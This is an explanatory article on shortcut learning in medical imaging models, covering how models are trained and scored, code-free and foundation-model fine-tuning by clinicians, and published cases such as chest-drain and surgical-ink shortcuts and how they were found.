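# Can domain experts without machine-learning training detect shortcuts in the models they fine-tune?

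## What is a shortcut, and who now trains models without machine-learning expertise?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Given several thousand chest X-rays, each labelled "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers agree with most of the labels. Only the labels guide this adjustment, so if an incidental detail often accompanies the diagnosis, such as a tube that a doctor has already put into the patient's chest, a model that relies on the tube can score as well as one that relies on the lung. It then fails on patients who have no tube. Researchers call this reliance on an incidental cue a shortcut.

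Building such a model used to take a data scientist. Radiologists, pathologists, ophthalmologists and other domain experts (specialists in the subject of the data with no machine-learning training) can now do it themselves, sometimes in an afternoon. Their tools calculate performance figures automatically, but a good figure can rest on a shortcut. Most of the evidence on whether these experts can detect this comes from medicine.

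### How a model is trained and scored

Most image models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network takes in an image and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the correct label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

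Few people still train models from scratch. A foundation model is a large model that a company or laboratory has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning means continuing that training on a smaller dataset for one task. A specialist with a few hundred labelled scans can fine-tune a model that she could not have trained from scratch.

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples, called held-out data, out of training. They usually divide one pool of images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set for the final score. External validation is a stricter test that uses data from a hospital, device or period that contributed nothing to training. In data leakage, information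 passes from the test data into training and makes the score too high. This can happen when two X-rays of one patient land on opposite sides of the split. To check the whole procedure, a developer can run a negative control, which means training on a label that nobody could learn from the input, such as randomly shuffled diagnoses, and confirming that the reported score falls to chance.

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. All four depend on the threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive; lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating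 characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some platforms instead report average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and also has a maximum of 1.

### A spurious correlation is in the data, a shortcut is in the model

People often use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally distinguishes them. A correlation between an input feature and the label is spurious if the feature is not one that should determine the answer. Such a correlation exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

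Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. If a hospital wanted to count how many patients had received a chest drain, the drain would be the relevant feature and the lung would be incidental. Deciding what belongs in R is therefore a medical judgement, which a radiologist is better equipped to make than an engineer.

The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a bird classifier can often identify them from the background alone. A correlation comes from data collection when, for example, every photograph of a waterbird carries the same photographer's signature. Testing on data from a new source is more likely to expose this second kind, because a signature peculiar to one collection will usually be missing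 from another. The correlation between collapsed lungs and drains may well persist at another hospital, since doctors everywhere use drains to treat the condition.

A model can use the incidental feature even when the relevant one is present, because training rewards any way of reaching a low loss and the labels do not specify which feature to use. Training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy. For example, a drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a small lung collapse may be one faint line near the ribs. Very large networks can also memorise the few training images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so they never need to learn the relevant feature properly. The eventual failure is a case of misgeneralization, in which a model behaves as intended on data like its training data but not on other data.

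### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds untreated collapsed lungs. In this invented example, the test set has 1,000 X-rays, and 200 of them show a collapsed lung. In 160 of those 200, a doctor has already inserted a chest drain to let the trapped air out. Of the other 800 X-rays, 40 show a drain inserted for another reason.

Suppose that training has produced a model that only detects drains. It flags 200 images, 160 of them correctly, and clears the remaining 800, 760 of them correctly. Its accuracy is (160 + 760) / 1,000, or 92%. Its sensitivity is 160 / 200, or 80%, and its specificity is 760 / 800, or 95%. The 40 collapsed lungs it misses belong to all 40 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, the untreated patients the hospital built the model to find.

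By contrast, a model that responds to the lung itself and not to drains might have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity whether or not a drain is present.

| Measure | Drain detector | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 1,000 images | 92% | 92% |
| Sensitivity, all images | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity, all images | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, 800 images without a drain | 95% | 94% |
| Untreated collapsed lungs found | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

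Both models have the same images, and so the same spurious correlation between drain and diagnosis, but only the drain detector uses it as a shortcut. Their overall scores are identical, and a user who checked accuracy on drain-free images would prefer the wrong model. Of the 800 drain-free images, 760 show no collapsed lung, so a program that always answered "no" would get 95% of them right.

A subgroup is a part of the data defined by a shared property. The useful subgroups here come from sorting the images by both diagnosis and cue (whether they show a drain), which gives four groups. The drain detector gets 100% in two of them and 0% in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the subgroup where a model does worst) is zero. The lung model's is 80%. However, computing worst-group accuracy requires someone to have thought of drains and recorded which images show one.

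A random test split does not help. Say the 1,000 test images are a random tenth of an archive of 10,000. If 80% of the archive's collapsed lungs have a drain, random selection keeps that proportion at about 80% in both the training and test sets, so the rule "drain means collapsed lung" works equally well in both. Drawing the split again or averaging over several splits changes nothing, since each split samples the same archive. A bigger test set only makes the 92% estimate more precise. That estimate is correct for further images from the archive, but the hospital needs to know the model's sensitivity in patients without a drain, which can be measured only on the 40 untreated collapsed lungs, 4% of the test images.

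### Code-free platforms

The oldest route now open to domain experts is the code-free platform, which trains a model from uploaded, labelled examples without any programming. In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues showed that this could work in medicine. Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images* reported that two physicians with no deep-learning experience studied on their own for ten hours and then built several image classifiers. The models did well at telling two classes apart but fell short on external data. The physicians used Google's AutoML Vision, and Ophthalmology Times' *Code free deep learning* describes their results as comparable to those of expert-built systems.

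In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues reported in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians who wrote no code had trained a model to infer a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Eye specialists do not know which features matter for this task. The model reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On patients from outside the training data, accuracy fell to 78.6% and specificity fell from 83.6% to 72.2%. Many of those patients had disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina, and Korot's team inferred from the drop that the model depends on that region. Shortcuts are hard to detect in a case like this because experts who cannot do the task by eye do not know which features should be relevant, and so cannot easily judge whether a suspicious one is a shortcut.

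Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, compare five studies of code-free models with five studies of models that engineers built by hand for similar tasks. Performance was broadly similar, but the paired studies used different datasets, so the comparison is weak. Wong and colleagues complain that researchers do not routinely validate their models externally. In their own tables, though, the clinicians did so more often than the engineers, with four of the five code-free studies reporting an external test and none of the hand-built ones.

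Results on those external tests varied. A screening model for diabetic eye disease kept its accuracy of 97%. A model that recognised the phases of cataract surgery lost only a little accuracy, from 96% to 93%, but its recall fell from 77% to 61% and its precision from 81% to 54%. Outside ophthalmology, *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* describes clinicians' models that matched or beat conventionally built ones and kept their performance on several external datasets. One of them trained in about three minutes. People without programming skills can evidently build models that work on external data, but none of these results shows which features the models used.

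The platforms train models in much the same way a programmer would. For *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals*, an ophthalmologist without coding experience built models on Google's and Amazon's platforms. The paper describes the process as starting from pretrained models and fine-tuning them on the uploaded images. Wong and colleagues, drawing on a comparison of platforms that Korot's group also published in 2021, put the cost of processing up to 35,000 images at under $100.

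*Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, by Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026), describes a model trained with one such service, Google's Vertex AI, on 420 public X-rays uploaded in August 2026. The platform reported an average precision of 0.987, but the model caught only 77% of the fractures. That percentage is uncertain because the test set had only 42 images. The published figures fit 10 fractures found out of 13, and if those were the counts, one more miss would have lowered the result by nearly eight points. The team could not establish whether X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and Google did not disclose what kind of network it had trained.

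Two weeks later, *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger exercise on the same platform. It used 9,540 retinal photographs, and training took under two hours. Average precision was 0.974, and the model detected 91% of the glaucoma cases in 954 test images. This test set is large enough to answer one objection to the fracture study, but the other still applies. The photographs were split by image rather than by patient, so a person's left eye could be in the training set and the right eye in the test set, and there was no external test.

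### What the platforms check, and what they leave to the user

Google's documentation now lists the product as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. By default, it randomly assigns 80% of the images to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* recommends this method as the easiest and says it works well in most cases. A user who wants to keep all of each patient's images in the same set has to mark which set each image belongs to before training. In *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a tutorial for clinicians, Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2023) advise splitting the data by patient manually and documenting the method.

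After training, the platform calculates precision and recall at a range of thresholds, average precision, and a confusion matrix, which is a table of true labels against predicted ones. It gives these overall and for each label. In the invented example, the user would see 80% for collapsed lungs and 95% for the rest, but no breakdown by whether a drain is present, because the drain is not a label. A newer feature puts an "outlier" badge on test images that differ from everything in the training set. An X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung would probably not get one, because it looks much like the thousands of normal X-rays without drains in the training data.

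Google Cloud's *Evaluate and iterate AutoML image classification models* gives some warnings that bear on shortcuts. It says that perfect precision and recall can mean the test data are too easy and the model may not generalise, and that random assignment can put near-duplicates into both the training and validation sets. For a doctor with several scans per patient, the greater danger is that random assignment can also put near-duplicates into both the training and test sets, where they inflate the final score.

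Google Cloud's *Prepare image training data for classification* asks for training data as close as possible to the data on which the model will work. This is the most important requirement, but no software enforces it. A hospital that trains a model on treated patients and deploys it on untreated ones has broken this rule, yet the platform will still accept the upload. The platform accepts as few as 10 images per label, though Google recommends about 1,000 and says its models are optimised for photographs of real-world objects. Its rule of thumb is that a model is unlikely to learn a label that a person could not learn to assign after looking at an image for a second or two. Korot's retinal model is a counterexample. When a model succeeds at something its users cannot see, they might treat the result as a discovery or as a reason to look for data leakage, and the metrics can't be used to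 tell which is right.

Other vendors' services are similar where their documentation covers the same points. AWS's *TestingData* explains that users of Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels can supply a test set or have the service create one from the training images. AWS's *DistributeDatasetEntries* describes a separate command that moves 20% of the training images to the test set. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* announces the retirement of the company's code-free image service, with support until September 25, 2028, and directs customers to the automated tools in Azure Machine Learning.

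Some platforms also offer heat maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced the prediction, according to an explanation method. In 2023 Thirunavukarasu and colleagues listed 13 no-code image platforms, five of which had some kind of explanation feature. The tutorial also found that some platforms make external validation, the most informative test, harder for clinicians by accepting only one image at a time or charging extra to deploy the model.

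### Fine-tuning a foundation model directly

A specialist can also fine-tune a foundation model without using a platform. Open medical models now handle many more kinds of data. MedGemma, Google's family of such models, originally handled mainly two-dimensional images and text. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that also handles whole CT and MRI volumes, complete pathology slides, series of chest X-rays taken over time, and documents such as laboratory reports. Google states that MedGemma is not yet clinical-grade and will likely need further fine-tuning, which in effect invites hospitals to do the last stage of training on their own data.

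Hosted fine-tuning of general-purpose models has become harder to get, at least from OpenAI. The company began letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o with images in October 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*, 2024). On May 7, 2026, it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, and GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions shut down eight days later. OpenAI also plans to end its hosted tools for evaluating models on November 30, 2026.

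A newcomer who would have used that service must now find another vendor or download an open model and run a training script. A script has no default dashboard, so it provides a test split, confusion matrix or subgroup comparison only if whoever wrote it included one. Domain experts without machine-learning training are unlikely to write the script unaided, so this route increasingly leads to the next one.

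### Code written by an AI system

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code to carry out requests made in ordinary language. Its users don't need to know how to program, and they aren't limited to the options a vendor offers.

*Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* (Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of such code. The team used records of 2,604 hip-fracture patients aged 65 or over from one Israeli hospital to predict who would die within a year of surgery. They built ten models by hand, then gave OpenAI's o3 model a structured prompt and ran the Python code it returned without changing it. That code called an automated model-selection tool, which chose a majority vote among three algorithms.

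The hand-built model reached an AUROC of 0.846 and the automated one 0.844. Their accuracies differed more, at 0.791 and 0.726, because the models used different thresholds to separate high risk from low risk. The automated model flagged 89% of the patients who died as high risk, compared with 59% for the hand-built model, but it also flagged 36% of the survivors, compared with 10%. A clinician who compared only the AUROCs would have thought the two models interchangeable. In a second comparison, on artificially rebalanced training data, at least one figure must be wrong, because the automated model's false-positive rate and specificity add up to 0.96 instead of 1. It is unclear whether the code or a copying error caused this.

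The study is limited as evidence about domain experts. The data were a table of 98 clinical variables, with no images and no fine-tuning. The authors included machine-learning researchers, who wrote the prompt to reproduce the method they had already worked out by hand. A coding agent also does more than deliver code to be run once, and o3 is now an old model that OpenAI will retire on December 11, 2026. Still, the result shows that by mid-2026 writing the code was no longer the obstacle. Shuchami and colleagues leave human experts to frame the question, check that the data suit it, review the code and judge whether the model makes clinical sense.

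That last judgement is hard to make. The two models ranked much the same variables as important, including age, blood albumin and a low body temperature during the operation. All are known risk factors, which is reassuring. But body temperature during surgery is not available beforehand, so a model meant to guide decisions before the operation could not use it. The agreement between the models does not rule out a shortcut either, because both were trained on the same hospital's records and would have been exposed to the same spurious correlations.

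### Three meanings of "detecting a shortcut"

Suspecting a cue means naming something in the data that might reveal the answer. A radiologist may do this before any model exists, by remembering that most of the collapsed lungs in the archive have been treated. It takes knowledge of the patients and of how the images were collected. Suspicion alone proves little about a model, since a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that the model never uses.

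Confirming that the model uses the cue takes an experiment. In the invented example, someone could count how many of the 40 untreated collapsed lungs the model detects. They could also erase the drain from an image and see whether the model's answer changes. An image edited in one respect for this purpose is called a counterfactual image. Both experiments take little mathematics, but the user needs to have a candidate cue in mind, know which images contain it, and have enough of the rare cases to count.

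Refusing to deploy is a decision about use, and it does not always accompany the other two. A team can confirm a shortcut and release the model anyway, because the overall score is high or because it expects the cue always to be present. It can also hold a model back without ever identifying a cue. Bachir and colleagues did roughly that with their fracture classifier, which they had not checked for shortcuts. They put it online as a working prediction service, which the platform made easy, but advised against clinical use until someone had tested it on outside data. Their reasons were that the model found only 77% of fractures, that the test set had only 42 images, and that some patients might have appeared in both the training and test data.

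## Which shortcuts have medical models learned, and how were they found?

The drain detector in the invented example has a real counterpart. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that another researcher had trained on this collection. A radiologist looked through the images the model had got wrong and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then recorded which of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its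 overall AUROC of 0.87 closely matched earlier published results and did not reveal the difference.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that popular chest X-ray datasets often contain images taken after treatment, when the patient already has a drain. The model relied on the drain to detect a collapsed lung, so it did worst on untreated patients. These patients most needed it, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

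The gap between the two groups is strong evidence of a shortcut, but not proof. Collapsed lungs with and without a drain may also differ in size or visibility, and Oakden-Rayner's team did not erase drains from images to see whether the scores changed.

### Ink on the skin

A study of skin cancer came closer to proof. Surgeons mark the skin with violet ink before an operation, and the ink can show up in dermoscopic images, the magnified photographs dermatologists use to examine moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma-detecting network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Julia Winkler was in the dermatology department at the University of Heidelberg (Healio, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training*, 2019). Her team photographed 107 harmless moles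 and 23 melanomas with and without ink.

With ink, the network's false alarms rose from 17 to 58 among the 107 harmless moles, and its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Both sets contained the same lesions, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. Heat maps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms.

AUROC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the melanoma scores of marked lesions generally, so it pushed many harmless moles over the threshold but changed the lesions' ranking only a little. Cropping out the ink raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked photographs. The skin around a lesion may therefore have affected the network even without ink, although cropping also changes how large the lesion appears.

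Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that the trained network responded to ink, not how it learned to.

### Traces of the hospital and its machines

Besides single objects such as drains and ink, a model can use the hospital itself as a cue, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained pneumonia models on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from Indiana University's network for external validation. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They suggest that Mount Sinai's rate was higher because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the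 radiology department, and because the labelling software counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive.

A pneumonia model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Results from the first two hospitals had already suggested a problem, because the model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In the pooled test set, roughly three quarters of these pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the image and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

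To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each group had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

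The imbalance improved the internal score, which a developer would normally see, but lowered the Indiana score, which was the one that mattered. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. Heat maps showed a strong contribution from the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

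A model trained only on one hospital's own patients can also learn shortcuts. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system. Their networks could use the image to predict all 20 variables the researchers tried, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00), whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority (0.79) and whether the hip was broken (0.78). Data about the hospital process alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image did.

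The scanner may be identifiable from an X-ray even if a fracture model doesn't use that information. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls the presence of such information cue encoding and the model's use of it cue reliance. Badgeley and colleagues tested for reliance by changing which patients they compared, without editing the X-rays. For each fracture image in the test set, they picked an image without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible.

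| How the comparison images were chosen | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching on only age and sex, the two variables most people would think of first, revealed almost nothing. When all the variables were matched, the model did no better than chance.

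The way the team adapted its network probably made the problem worse. They started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those. The scanner model was the best single predictor of eight of the ten numbers, which left little capacity to represent a thin fracture line. A hip-fracture model from Adelaide kept its AUROC of 0.99 under similar matching. Its developers had cropped the images to the hip joint, kept them at a much higher resolution and trained on about twice as many examples. However, its test was easier because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on.

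### Datasets assembled from different sources

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the two-hospital problem, because developers needed X-rays of infected patients quickly and many took them from a different source than their X-rays of uninfected patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its negative images came from ChestX-ray14. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to the disease, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

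Models trained this way did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop, but simpler models had the same problem, and the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

The team then used heat maps to find candidate cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the left and right markers. They also highlighted the image edges and arrows drawn on the image. To find more candidate cues, the team trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and annotations.

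Finally, the team edited images by hand and confirmed that the models used both the side markers and the patient's position. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the models' predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

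Removing the markers would still have left other possible shortcuts, such as contrast and sharpness, which are properties of every X-ray. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. The researchers then ran these networks on COVID-19 datasets to see whether contrast or sharpness alone could separate infected from uninfected patients.

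In COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, image contrast alone could distinguish positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.81, and sharpness alone with 0.84. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. A model trained on data from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months, reached 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. Choosing between the two models by their internal scores would have favored the COVIDx model, which did little better than chance on outside data.

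The detectives found little or no such cue in the three outside datasets, which medical professionals had curated. This is some evidence that domain experts can keep a shortcut out through how they collect data, even if they never look for one in a model. But the comparison involves only a few datasets, and drawing both groups of patients from the same places may matter more than who collects the data. DeGrave's team found a large drop in performance even for models trained on images from a single Spanish region, where the images of infected and uninfected patients came from separate collections made at different times.

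### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has found shortcuts in less familiar kinds of image. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. Doctors can use it to map blood oxygen without cutting or injecting anything. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four machines of the same make and model. Two of them had imaged the calves of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs.

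The machines left different traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings of electronic noise. Even after the team corrected these as well as it could, a network identified which machine had produced an image with an AUROC of 1.0. Its AUROC was still 0.98 when it was given only a patch 3 mm across, about 1% of the image. The AUROC for diagnosing the disease was only about 0.77, so a model in training could learn to recognize the machine more easily than the disease.

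Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the machine was correlated with disease in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that is 0 when the variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. Bias was already clear at 0.25. If each machine scanned the same number of people and half of all the people were ill, a phi of 0.25 would mean 62.5% of one machine's patients were ill and 37.5% of the other's. Two clinics could easily differ by that much. At the extremes, the model's answers depended only on the machine, and at 0 the team found no significant difference between machines.

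The researchers created these correlations by selecting patients, so the study shows that models can learn such shortcuts but not that any model in use has. The two machines were also different versions of the product, which may explain part of the fingerprint.

The same group had already found that photoacoustic models for this disease can rely on a different cue, the patient's sex (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*). The 2026 data contained a stronger trace of the machine than of the patient's sex.

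Preparing the images can also introduce a cue. Researchers often remove the skull from brain scans before training, which is called skull-stripping. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that models trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease relied mainly on brain volume rather than the fine structure of the tissue. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's, so whether volume counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. It would count as one for a clinician who wanted early signs in the tissue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines chest X-ray shortcuts in a model trained on medical images and text.

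### What an expert could have seen

*RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, groups the well-established causes of shortcuts by origin: differences between hospitals or departments, patient traits, and medical devices. Sorting the cues by whether a person can see them is more useful for determining who can detect the shortcuts.

| Cue | Can an expert see it? | What first pointed to it | What tied it to the model's answers |
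|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Yes, and can name it | A radiologist's review of errors | Lower AUROC without a drain |
| Surgical ink | Yes, and can name it | A dermatology team chose to test it | The same lesions with and without ink |
| Side markers, patient position | Yes, but easily overlooks it | A lower score on outside data, then heat maps | Edited X-rays |
| Contrast and sharpness | In one image, but hardly as an average difference | Poor outside scores even without markers | Detective networks, plus poor outside scores |
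| Scanner traces in hip X-rays | Mostly not | Networks trained to name the scanner | Matched patients |
| Photoacoustic fingerprint after correction | Mostly not | Networks trained to name the machine | Varied link between machine and disease |

Subject knowledge led researchers to the drain shortcut and probably to the ink shortcut. A radiologist knows that a drain means the patient has already been treated, and that a model which needs to see one is therefore useless in an emergency department. Researchers then measured the shortcuts' effects using new drain labels and new photographs. Software could also have helped find the drain shortcut. Oakden-Rayner's team automatically sorted the pneumothorax images into groups according to how the model represented them internally. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with the most errors and in 84% of those in the group with the fewest.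 The software could not identify drains as the difference, so someone still had to look at the images and recognise them. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the known subgroups.

For markers and patient position, researchers used outside data to detect that something was wrong and engineering methods to identify the cue. They then used subject knowledge to judge whether a region highlighted on a heat map was medically relevant. Radiologists do not normally look at the edge of an X-ray for signs of COVID-19, so a heat map that highlights it is suspicious.

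Researchers found the cues that people cannot see mostly through engineering. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can pick up a patient's age, sex or race from several kinds of medical image, and that these traits can then serve as proxies for the diagnosis. Korot's model, which inferred sex from retinal photographs, is another example. Looking harder at the images would not reveal these cues, but knowing how the hospital works might. Badgeley's team could match patients on pain, falls and order priority only because someone knew that these factors affect who gets an X-ray and had the records to check.

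### Experts had already looked at many of these images

The history of these cases gives several reasons to doubt that a specialist would have caught all the visible cues and that an engineer is needed only for the invisible ones.

Zech's team included researchers from departments of medicine, radiology and neurosurgery. One of their networks distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, so that air looked white, and distinctive text. These differences are easy to see, but the team wrote that "they only became apparent to us after manual image review".

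Both radiologists and AI researchers had reported accurate COVID-19 detectors before DeGrave's team tested that kind of model. Most X-rays a radiologist reads have side markers, and radiologists normally have no reason to pay attention to the markers' style.

Comparing models with specialists did not necessarily reveal shortcuts either, because such comparisons count correct answers, and a model can give a correct answer for the wrong reason. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked in radiology departments, compared a chest X-ray algorithm with practising radiologists in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*. Oakden-Rayner's team later measured the drain effect in a model that reproduced that work's procedure. In dermatology, *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes a melanoma network that had higher specificity than the 58 dermatologists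 it was compared with.

Specialists normally read one image at a time, which makes shortcuts hard to see. An X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain looks ordinary on its own. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the cases the model missed and notices that they have no drains. The radiologist in Oakden-Rayner's study found the shortcut after sorting the images by the model's errors, which many others who worked with the same dataset may never have done.

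Researchers who recognise a cue must also decide what to do about it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites the finding that ink made harmless moles look malignant to a model, but its authors kept images with surgical markings in their data. They reasoned that ink was probably less of a problem for them because every lesion in their set needed removal and none was benign. That addresses the original error, but ink could still mislead a model in a new way if doctors had outlined the thicker melanomas more often, which they acknowledge as a theoretical risk.

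Some evidence also favours the experts. In 2018, Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumothorax model might detect chest tubes instead and miss untreated patients in an emergency department. They credited the observation about tubes to earlier work, so someone who knew the images had suspected the right cue before Oakden-Rayner's team published its measurements.

These cases don't show how often specialists detect shortcuts. A specialist who notices a problem like the chest drains early and fixes the dataset has little reason to publish a paper about it, so the published cases overrepresent shortcuts that people missed. Some of the cases also come from a small circle of researchers who were looking for such failures. Zech and Badgeley worked on both the pneumonia and hip studies, Oakden-Rayner co-authored the hip study, and his drain study used a model that Zech had trained.

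Most of these discoveries also took skills that a domain expert without machine-learning training lacks, such as training a second network or building generative models. The main exception is the ink experiment, which, apart from the heat maps, required only a surgical marker, a camera, 130 lesions and access to the finished model. A dermatologist who suspected that the ink affected the model's predictions could have run that part without knowing how the network worked.

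## Does starting from a foundation model prevent shortcuts?

Specialists who fine-tune a model today usually start from a foundation model, which may protect them from shortcuts. A pretrained model already represents shapes, textures and often anatomy, so it needs fewer labelled examples, and a hospital can choose a few hundred examples more carefully than a hundred thousand. Its training data may also include the same kind of tissue from many laboratories. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes this expected benefit for pathology but calls the evidence mixed, because an independent benchmark found that foundation models still perform differently from site to site.

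A model fine-tuned from a foundation model can still learn shortcuts. The foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and fine-tuning connects those features to a label. Rich features describe the chest drain as well as the lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that if a cue is identifiable from the image and correlated with the label, nothing discourages the part of the model that makes the diagnosis from using it.

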